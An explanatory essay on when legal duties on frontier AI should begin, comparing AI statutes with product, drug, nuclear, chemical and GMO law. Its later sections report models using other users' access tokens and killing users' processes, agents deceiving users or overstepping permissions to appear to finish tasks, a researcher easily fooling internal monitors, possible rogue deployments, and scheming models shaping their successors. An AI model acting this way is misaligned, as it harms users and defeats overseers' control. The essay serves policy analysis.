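# When should duties on frontier AI begin: at training, at internal use or at release?

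## At what points can a duty attach to a frontier model?

Most product law applies to a maker once its product goes on sale. Since 2023, governments have written rules for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these rules apply earlier, when a company plans or begins a large training run, and a few apply when the company uses the model in its own work. Legislators usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's legislators set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

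Suppose a company trains a very capable model, uses it for its own research and never sells it. Because the company never enters a market, which laws apply, and when, depends on the wording of each rule. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, put a version of this problem to policymakers. They trace the difficulty to assumptions that regulators inherited from product law: that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from outside users, and that obligations attach at market entry. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to carry past 10^26 operations. But it never has to publish a transparency report on the model, because that duty begins only when a third party gets access. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment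 in the AI Act*, calls the European law's coverage of internal deployment an open question.

### The stages of a model's life

During planning no model exists yet, but the developer can estimate roughly how much compute the training run will take, because it has to reserve computing capacity, choose a model size and gather data in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate training compute before the run starts and, if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, notify the Commission within two weeks. At this stage, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. A provider that wants to argue that its model will be less capable than the most advanced ones can submit predicted benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller runs.

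Pre-training is the long run on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of this run, excluding any smaller experiments that may come before it. During pre-training, the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, are on the developer's machines. Engineers can test intermediate versions, but these give limited evidence about the finished model. Only the staff running the training have access, but an intruder could steal the weights even at this stage, well before there is a product. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required cybersecurity protections before training began.

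Post-training follows the original training run and includes fine-tuning on narrower data, reinforcement learning (rewarding the outputs that the developer wants) and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name, gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, which makes a developer's forecasts from the planning stage less reliable. The California Legislature included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in SB 53's compute total, so a model can cross 10^26 after its original run has finished. By this stage, several versions of the model exist side by side. One may be a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes companies experimenting with such versions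 in research while keeping them from the public.

During evaluation, the developer measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, often with help from outside testers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. Without that exception, sharing a model for outside testing would trigger the duties that apply at release, which would discourage companies from seeking such tests.

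Staff then begin using the model. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". By "system" they mean a model together with surrounding parts such as prompts and databases. Kwon and Casper adopt nearly the same definition but add that the system is functioning, doing tasks and producing value, which distinguishes it from a tool that engineers are still building. At this stage, employees and sometimes other AI systems can access the model. An internal research system may run code on the developer's servers, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do, and may also launch training runs.

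It is less clear what a developer knows about a model by the time internal use begins. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies may discover abilities, including harmful ones, through everyday use by staff before any systematic test finds them. They also expect safeguards to be weaker internally than on released models, since safeguards often reduce capability and a company's reputation depends less on what its own employees see. They call this comparison speculative because outsiders have little information about internal practice.

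Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and define internally deployed models by the work they do, such as AI research, generating training data, safety work and maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use the same model. The two definitions therefore classify some released models differently. If a model keeps writing training code for the company after its public launch, it is still internally deployed under this definition, but not under the one from Stix and colleagues. The Stix definition suits the question of whether a law covers a model that outsiders never get, but the job-based one is better for determining whether a law covers risky work inside a company. Pistillo adds that exclusive internal use can be temporary or can last for the model's whole life. A rule that takes effect at release eventually covers a model in the temporary case, sometimes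 after months, but never covers one that stays internal.

A developer may next give a few selected customers access to the model. This is a cautious commercial step, but it is often the decisive one in law. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to "a third party", so one customer is enough. According to the European Commission, a company places a model on the market in the EU when it first supplies the model there commercially for others to use or distribute, even if it charges nothing. This definition sets no minimum number of customers either. The developer also starts to hear from users it does not employ, though it still chooses them.

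After general release, anyone can use the model through an online interface or, in some cases, download the weights. According to Kwon and Casper, information then starts to come from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Regulators can use all of it without the developer's cooperation. So people know the most about the model when the developer has the least control over who uses it, and a company that has published the weights cannot withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

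Modification continues after release, so drafters have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission treats a provider's own later development as part of the same model's lifecycle. If someone else modifies the model, the Commission's *General FAQ* makes that actor a provider only when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. In SB 1047, the California Legislature chose a fixed threshold, under which fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the European threshold is 10^26, more than three times the Californian one. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for modifications, but it requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model. Large developers must also describe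 in their own published frameworks how they decide what is substantial.

### Trigger, threshold and duty

Debates about these rules often mix up three separate choices. The trigger is the event that starts a duty, such as the start of a training run or a release. The threshold determines which models or companies are covered. The duty is what the developer must then do, whether that is reporting something, writing a plan, running tests, or stopping.

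California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers at two points, which could be months apart. Both sets of duties would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the ability to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, including mass casualties, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond its own training, its evaluation or legal compliance.

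Laws with the same compute threshold can impose very different duties. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that SB 1047 and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 both used 10^26, but the order required only reporting for models above that threshold, while the bill required much more. Thresholds can also depend on the company. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A government can also define a category of models without binding anyone. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a class of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, does not require licensing or preclearance.

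The point at which a duty begins limits what it can require. Before training, a developer can announce a planned run, secure its servers or write a protocol, but it cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Any safety measure required that early therefore rests on a forecast. An analysis by the California State Assembly reproduces a warning that measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. SB 1047 was one response to this problem, placing planning duties before training and assessment duties later.

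Triggers can be grouped by the stage at which they operate. A development-stage trigger operates when a developer plans, begins or conducts training. An internal-use trigger operates when the developer uses the model within its own organisation. A market-entry trigger operates when the developer sells, releases or otherwise offers the model to outsiders. A statute's wording does not always make it immediately clear which kind it contains. The word "deploy" is especially ambiguous, because engineers also use it for internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts in early 2025 and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. In SB 53 it cannot, because the definition requires a third party, and separate provisions address internal use. The European Commission extends "placing on the market" to some internal processes, including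 those essential for providing a service to others, although the phrase suggests only market entry.

### Why the stages overlap

In practice, training and internal use overlap, because developers save snapshots of a model during training and staff start using them. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Pistillo, the company deployed several snapshots for provisional internal use throughout late-stage training, with growing uptake. Charnock and colleagues quote a similar statement about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and one from OpenAI that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. In that last case, the tool was helping to produce its own next version.

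A model can also come into use without anyone deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper describe companies coming to rely on models that began as experiments, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. Staff try a snapshot of the model on a few tasks, connect it to more tools, then build routines around it. Meanwhile, engineers keep fine-tuning it, and one model may become several variants for different teams. This work also provides evidence about the model, since an engineer who has a snapshot repair code learns where the snapshot fails.

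Snapshots saved during training can also complicate the compute threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a snapshot saved at 9 × 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier model, even though its developer is already a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold. The European Commission avoids this problem by treating every version from the start of the large pre-training run onward as the same model.

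Small differences in wording can greatly change when a duty begins. Under SB 1047, a single use outside the model's own training and evaluation would have triggered the duty, so a snapshot that wrote code for a different model would have been covered, while one that helped debug its own training run might have been exempt. SB 53 ties a review of risks and safeguards to the decision to use a model "extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively", so a snapshot could be in daily use for some time before its developer concluded that the word applied.

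## Why do most product laws wait for the sale, and which do not?

The European Union regulates many goods, from lifts to radios, through laws that share basic definitions, several of which the AI Act borrows. Authorities and companies look up their meaning in the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) describes as useful but not binding. The Commission calls placing a product on the market "the most decisive point in time" for applying these laws. The framework may change, since a proposal to revise it was expected in the third quarter of 2026 (European Parliament, March 2026).

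### Why the sale is a convenient starting point

The guide mostly states rules, so readers have to infer part of the reasoning from what the rules cover. They mainly cover products that pass from the maker to someone else. A company places a product on the market only if it offers or agrees to transfer ownership, possession or another right in it to another person. A company that makes something for its own use normally falls outside these laws. So does a European factory that produces only for export, even if its goods would fail European requirements. In both cases, nobody on the Union market receives the product.

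The product must also be finished. A company that agrees to build a machine to a customer's specifications has not yet placed it on the market, because the machine has not been built. Once it is built, someone can test the actual machine. By the time of the sale, the manufacturer must have designed the product to meet the legal requirements, assessed its risks, compiled a technical file and carried out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product complies. In practice, the sale is a deadline and much of the safety work happens before it, but that deadline never arrives for a manufacturer that doesn't supply the product.

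Sales are also easy to observe. Inspectors can browse a website, visit a warehouse, take a sample and look for the CE marking, which the manufacturer uses to declare that a product complies. The European Commission places this work, known as market surveillance, at the "marketing stage", and expects authorities to use consumer complaints, media reports and accident records when choosing what to inspect. The sale also determines which rules apply, because a product must meet those in force when it first enters the market. Distributors can usually go on selling it if the rules change later. This suits EU product law, which also aims to let goods move freely between member states.

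Laws that wait for the sale also leave room for experiments. A manufacturer can hand over pre-production units for testing without placing them on the market. It can also show a prototype at a trade fair if the prototype is safe, expert operators control it, and a sign states that it cannot be sold until it complies.

### What this reasoning takes for granted

These rules work well if the danger stays on the maker's premises until the product leaves. They also depend on manufacture ending and the product then staying roughly as it was when tested. Perhaps the most basic assumption is that a manufacturer earns nothing from a product it keeps in the warehouse, so a dangerous product will sooner or later reach a buyer and the law will apply.

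All of these assumptions can fail for a frontier model. Its developer can profit from it for years without a customer, by using it to write code or do research. Its manufacture also has no clear end. The European Commission's guide treats a modified product as new if the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment and either the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. But this applies only if someone also makes the modified product available or, under some laws, puts it into service. If engineers fine-tune a model every week and nobody outside the company receives it, a duty triggered only by market entry never applies, however much the risk grows.

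Some EU product laws, such as those on machinery, measuring instruments, civil explosives and equipment for explosive atmospheres, cover products that manufacturers make for their own use. Some laws also apply when a product is put into service, and when an employer provides the product for employees, that means its first use. Authorities may inspect workplaces as well as shops. The likely reason is that a press that a factory builds for itself can crush the factory's own workers. EU product law therefore already has something close to an internal-use trigger, but only for some categories of goods.

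The line between own use and supply is not entirely clear even for ordinary goods. The law firm Cooley points out in *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) that new wording in the EU's 2022 Blue Guide suggests that supplying a product to one's own employees can count as placing it on the market. This appears to conflict with an older statement, still in the guide, that making a product for one's own use does not count.

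### Drugs, reactors and chemicals

In the United States, a company normally needs marketing approval before it can distribute a new drug. To test the drug on people first, it files an investigational new drug application (IND), which exempts it from that requirement for the trial. eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* (2026) covers any experiment in which one or more people are given the drug. Test-tube and animal tests are exempt if the company follows the shipping rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the application takes effect 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

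The danger is to the people who take the drug, and the FDA examines more as their number grows. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, and the agency concentrates on their safety. Phase 2 usually has no more than several hundred subjects, and Phase 3 can have several thousand. In these later phases the FDA also reviews whether the trial is scientifically sound enough to show that the drug works. The company may not distribute the drug commercially during any of these phases, so it can spend years under federal supervision before it has a product to sell.

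Early supervision may lead companies to run their first trials in other countries. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said China had begun four times as many Phase 1 trials as the United States since at least 2024. The figure does not show how much of the difference is due to the IND rules, and Cooley also notes that research has been moving abroad for a long time. The FDA has nevertheless started a pilot programme to speed up applications. According to Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, the programme focuses more on what happens before the 30-day review than on the review itself. If legislators set an early trigger for AI, preparing the filing would probably also take companies longer than the official waiting period.

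Applied to AI, the drug rule would not cover training or isolated tests and would begin with the first use that could affect real people, which is closer to an internal-use trigger than to a development-stage one. But the first real use of a model is much harder to identify than the first dose of a drug, since staff may gradually start using snapshots of it. Trial subjects also normally give informed consent, whereas people outside the company whose computer systems were damaged by a model would not have agreed to the risk.

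Nuclear plants are a better match for a company that uses its model without releasing it. A power company can run a reactor for decades and sell only the electricity, so a law that waited for the sale of the reactor would do nothing to prevent an accident that releases radioactive material into the surrounding area. Section 185 of the US Atomic Energy Act provides for a permit before construction and a licence before operation. A company can instead apply for a combined licence, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still find, before the plant starts up, that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence.

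Building a nuclear plant releases no radiation, but the law still begins at construction, probably in part because the site and basic design determine how bad an accident could be and both are very expensive to change afterwards. A regulator that saw the plant only once it was finished would also be under heavy pressure to approve it.

The commission's Part 50 rules have long allowed it to issue a construction permit before the applicant has supplied all the technical information on a design. The applicant must have identified the safety features that still need research and have a programme for carrying it out, and the commission must have reasonable assurance that the open questions will be answered by the time construction ends. SB 1047 would similarly have required a safety protocol before training and a risk assessment before use.

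Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with nuclear operators, whose plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Inspectors could plausibly work the same way at an AI company. Licensing construction is harder to apply to AI, because engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how much radioactive material it will hold, but a developer can infer much less about a model's abilities from its training plan. An intruder could also copy a model's weights and run them anywhere, which isn't possible with a reactor.

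For new chemicals, US law ties duties to manufacture or import rather than sale. Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the company has also had to wait for the agency to decide whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk. The agency's rules count production for the company's own use as commercial manufacture, so a company cannot avoid the notice by keeping the chemical inside its own plant. Starting this early makes sense because production can expose workers and pollute air or water before the company has sold anything.

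TSCA exempts small quantities of a chemical that a company makes only for research, including research to develop a product, if the company tells the people doing the work about any health risks it has reason to suspect. The EU's REACH regulation on chemicals also allows for research, but with different rules for scientific and product research. The American exemption is a little like a compute threshold, since it exempts small experiments but not large operations. But the amount of a chemical directly affects how many people it could reach. Training compute indicates what a model can do, and the number of people the model could affect depends much more on how the company uses it than on training compute. The research exemption would also work badly for AI if developers could describe most of their internal use as product research.

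### Separate rules for the laboratory and the release

The EU's laws on genetically modified organisms offer the most detailed comparison, because separate directives cover laboratory work and release into the environment. *Directive 2009/41/EC on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms* (2009) covers contained work with bacteria, viruses and other micro-organisms, including animal and plant cells in culture. Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of modified organisms, including plants and animals, whether for a field trial or for sale.

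Suppose a company modifies a bacterium to produce an industrial enzyme, grows it in its own tanks and sells only the enzyme. The contained-use directive applies from the start, even though the bacterium never enters the market. It defines contained use to include genetically modifying an organism as well as growing, storing, transporting, destroying or otherwise using it. In the terms used for AI, the directive has both a development-stage trigger and an internal-use trigger.

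The company must first assess the risks to human health and the environment, including those from waste. The assessment puts the planned activity into one of four classes, from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4, and each class has its own level of containment. If the class is in doubt, the company must apply the stricter measures unless it has enough evidence for the weaker ones and the authority agrees. The class depends on the activity as well as the organism, so the same bacterium might need different containment in a different process.

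Before using a building for this kind of work for the first time, the company must notify the national authority. What happens next depends on the class:

- **Class 1:** Later activities need no further notice, but the company must keep a record of each assessment and show it to the authority on request.
- **Class 2:** The company sends another notification. It can begin immediately if the building has already been through the procedure for class 2 or higher. Otherwise it waits 45 days, unless the authority objects or lets it start sooner.
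- **Classes 3 and 4:** The company needs written consent. The authority has 45 days to decide if the building already has clearance for work of the same or a higher class, and 90 days in other cases.

All of these periods pause while the authority waits for more information or consults the public. The authority can also change the conditions, limit how long the activity may last, or suspend it.

If a failure of containment could seriously endanger people outside the building, there must be an emergency plan before work begins. Once work is under way, the company must review its assessment periodically, and immediately if it has reason to think that the containment is no longer adequate or that new scientific knowledge has made the assessment out of date. After an accident, the company must tell the authority at once what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantities, and what it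 has done in response. The authority must then alert any other member states that the accident could affect.

A company can ask the authority to keep commercial information confidential, but not the general characteristics of the organism, the location, the class of activity, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable harmful effects. It cannot withhold these on the grounds that it has no product on sale.

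Now suppose the company wants to spray the bacterium on polluted soil to see whether it breaks down oil. This is a deliberate release, because the company is no longer using containment to limit the organism's contact with people and the environment. Directive 2001/18/EC requires an environmental risk assessment and written consent before the trial, even though the company still isn't selling anything. The authority has 90 days to respond, and the member state must consult the public, which is optional under the contained-use directive.

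Selling the bacterium requires a separate consent. Other member states can comment or object. The seller must label the bacterium as genetically modified and have a plan for monitoring it after release. Consent lasts at most ten years before renewal. The preamble describes a step-by-step principle, under which containment decreases and the scale of release increases only if the previous step gave satisfactory results.

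The duties differ because each stage carries different dangers. In the laboratory, the main worry is an accident, so the law concentrates on buildings, waste, emergency plans and inspections. In a field trial or after a sale, the organism is meant to be in the environment, so the law concentrates on its effects there. The European Union also coordinated the two directives. It excluded organisms disposed of without containment from the 2009 directive, noting that the release directive may apply instead. Organisms that already have consent for sale are mostly exempt from the contained-use rules, provided that users follow any conditions of the consent.

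This is the closest comparison to a model on a company's servers. The preamble justifies regulating laboratories partly on the grounds that escaped micro-organisms can reproduce and spread across borders. Stolen weights don't reproduce by themselves, but people can copy them indefinitely, and no government could count on getting every copy back. Classifying activities would also suit AI. An isolated test of a model carries different risks from letting the same model change production code, and a law could require a simple record for the first and prior consent for the second.

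Containment is harder to define for AI than for modified organisms. Microbiologists have established measures for each containment level, such as sealed systems and filtered air, and the directive sets them out in an annex. AI has no equivalent that regulators and companies generally accept. It is also doubtful whether ordinary internal deployment counts as contained use. A modified bacterium in a sealed tank has very little contact with the outside world, but a model that writes software for the company's customers or has internet access may affect many outsiders while its weights remain on the developer's servers. Some internal deployment would look more like a field trial under the logic of the GMO directives. An AI law that copied them would need to define containment by what the model can access and affect, as well as by who can use it or obtain its weights.

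### When making something is already dangerous

In these cases, the law begins early because making, testing or using the thing can hurt people before any sale. Those people may be trial subjects, a reactor's neighbours, chemical workers or people living near a laboratory. Some of them work for the company or have agreed to take part, but they all bear a risk from somebody else's project, and a check at the point of sale would come too late to protect them.

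Laws that apply before sale also take effect at different points. Drug law leaves out animal experiments, and TSCA leaves out research in small quantities. GMO law covers laboratory work, but requires little more than an initial notice and good records when the risk is negligible. A law on frontier models could therefore apply early without requiring permission for every training run.

Kwon and Casper observe that nuclear and drug regulators gain visibility before external deployment, when the risks are least well understood, and that AI regulation mostly does the reverse. This is a good reason not to treat market entry as the default trigger, but a weaker argument for any particular earlier one. Drug, nuclear and chemical law each started from a physical way people get hurt, such as swallowing a compound or breathing contaminated air. GMO law is the partial exception, since its drafters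 acknowledged that they did not fully know the nature and scale of the risks, and responded with case-by-case assessment. Whether frontier models belong with these technologies depends on how much harm a model can do from inside the company that built it.

### China's rule for public services

China's rules on generative AI apply only once a service is offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public.

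The exclusion therefore covers internal use as well as research, and it has no compute threshold. A company could train the country's most capable model and use it throughout its own business without coming under these measures, though other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity might still apply. The trigger, as worded, may come even later than SB 53's, because supplying a model to a single business customer is not clearly a service to the public. An earlier draft, published in April 2023, would also have applied to research and development.

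Once a company offers a public service, some of its duties cover work it did much earlier. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis for using personal information. A company that plans to release a model therefore has to consider these rules before training, much as a manufacturer has to design a machine with its sale in mind. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

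Starting duties when a service opens to the public suits the measures' main concern, which is what the public will read, see and hear. Article 4, for example, prohibits content that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, and requires providers to take steps against discrimination. A model that only employees use exposes the public to little of this material. The same starting point would suit a law about stolen weights or models that attack other computers poorly, because both can happen before the company opens a service to the public.

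## How much can happen before a model is released?

OpenAI had a working GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites it as a model that was available internally before release. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development. The figure therefore doesn't show how much staff used the model for everyday work.

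Anthropic has been more explicit about everyday work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic explains that staff used pre-release snapshots of the model in the company's coding tool, largely for ordinary programming. Pistillo quotes a similar statement from the card for Opus 4.7, which the company used "substantially internally" before deploying it. Anthropic does not say in these statements how long the internal use lasted.

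Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the best-documented dates. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues estimate that staff had the model for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it, and they expect internal use for weeks or months before an announcement to be normal at frontier companies. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. A week after the announcement, it released Opus 4.7, which it described as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview. Anyone judging the company by its newest public model would have underestimated what its staff were using.

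These cases are too few to give a typical gap, and there are signs that it could grow. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected public deployment. One participant said a company could still earn money from a large model it never releases by using it to teach the cheaper models it sells. Participants also saw pressure to release models, mainly from the need for revenue.

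Releasing a model does not necessarily end the internal risk. Maheshwari and colleagues still count a released model as an internal risk if the company runs it with more capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than its customers get.

### The argument that possession is enough

In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the case for earlier rules in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short post by Lawrence Chan. Chan begins by observing that companies' safety policies and most outside evaluations focus on testing a model before public release. Such testing suits ordinary products, and would suit AI too if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

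Chan holds that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can create large risks for people outside the company. Thieves could take the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model could act against its developer's intentions. A test shortly before release does little about theft and comes too late for anything that has already happened inside the company. Chan therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecasting them before training, securing the weights, and disclosing how the company manages these risks.

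Chan also distinguishes the danger from staff using a model, which ends when they stop, from the danger of theft. Once training has produced the weights, someone can steal them even if nobody ever runs the model again. This is an argument for starting security duties at training, whereas duties about misuse or loss of control could wait until internal use begins.

This was mostly a forecast when Chan wrote it. The evidence has since grown, but much more for some of these dangers than for others.

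### Theft and misuse by insiders

The reasoning about theft is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that dangerous models could spread from a laboratory that had decided not to release them. It cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. But Meta had already been sharing LLaMA's weights with approved researchers, so the case shows how easily copies spread once outsiders have them, not that intruders can take weights from a company's own servers.

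Outsiders would also struggle to judge how bad a theft could be. Charnock and colleagues point out that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models, and what a thief could do with them, are especially hard to assess. Chan concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of. Secrecy helps the largest companies least, because people already assume they are training new models.

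Insider misuse has the weakest evidence. Chan suggests that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, but gives no example. The opportunity for misuse is well established. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview confirms that a "helpful-only" version without safeguards existed during training, and the company used it in its risk evaluations. Judging whether anyone would abuse such access means predicting how people will behave, and companies have an obvious reason not to publicise a case. Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to report on insider threats, but mainly to regulators in confidence.

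Stix and colleagues worry more about a company's leaders than about a rogue employee. In one of their two main scenarios, a company uses its internal models to make very rapid progress without outsiders noticing, and gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. This is also a forecast, and it depends on how much models can speed up research.

### Models that exceed their instructions

There is much better evidence that models take unauthorised actions inside companies. Anthropic's staff made hundreds of observations of Opus 4.6's behaviour while using it before release. In one case, an engineer asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing service, but the model had no login. It searched an internal system, found another user's access token and used that. In another case, it found a token for the company's chat service and used it to post a question in a public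 channel from its user's account. It also once shut down all of a user's processes because one appeared to be broken.

Anthropic then had an older model, Opus 4.5, check about 10% of the new model's actions in the company's coding tool. The check found more incidents of the same kind but nothing worse. Anthropic saw no sign of systematic deception and considered the model about as trustworthy as its predecessor. The harm was small and fell on the company's own staff. But the access that made the incidents possible is normal for an engineer's assistant, and a more capable model that behaved the same way could do more damage.

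Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview might damage internal infrastructure, so it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, its first such review. The review found nothing that stopped the rollout. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, notes that the most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked systems had been hard to reproduce in a test. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved.

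This evidence supports both sides. A duty to test before internal use would probably have missed the worst behaviour, because the company's own review missed it. But a system card published at release describes incidents that are already over, in versions that customers will never use.

METR has since assessed several companies together in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. It asked what the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the method and conclusions.

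METR assessed the agents' abilities using benchmarks, open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and information from the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. To assess behaviour, METR examined public and private incident reports and ran its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped their permissions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

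A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the safeguards by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

METR assessed AI agents that companies were already using internally and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expects sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. AI models have also already harmed an outside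 company: The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Models that build stronger models

Stix and colleagues point out that the most advanced models exist first inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company has a strong reason to use a new model to do their work. If the model speeds up research, the company gets a better model sooner, which it can use the same way. Companies that are already ahead would then extend their lead. They might also release less, because a public model helps competitors.

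A model doing this research could be "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It could use its work to gain access to more resources while avoiding detection, and might influence the design of its successors. Human staff would find this harder to notice as they delegated more of the research.

The early steps have good support. Stix and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic says it uses Mythos Preview heavily in-house for coding and generating data. It also trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models, so older models already contribute directly to newer ones.

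It is less certain that this work speeds up further AI development. Anthropic set a threshold for research automation, which a model crosses if it compresses two years of progress into one. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. The model's gains were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to other causes, and said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The final steps, in which a scheming model shapes its successors or a company gains political power unnoticed, remain forecasts. METR found that agents had not seized long-term power, which is some evidence that the models of early 2026 were not shaping their successors in this way.

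Using a model in research matters for the timing of legal duties even if the model isn't scheming. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release, since a company's internal choices determine which public models will exist and how soon. If duties begin only at release, they might therefore cover a model's successor but never the model that did the research.

### What unreleased models found in cryptography

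In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

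Earlier signs came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can matter to the whole public before it has any customers. It also adds a danger that Chan's list does not quite cover. An intruder might be able to exploit the December findings without stealing the model, using only a written description of the method. That description would be far smaller than the model's weights and easier to smuggle out, and a law that protected only the weights would not cover it.

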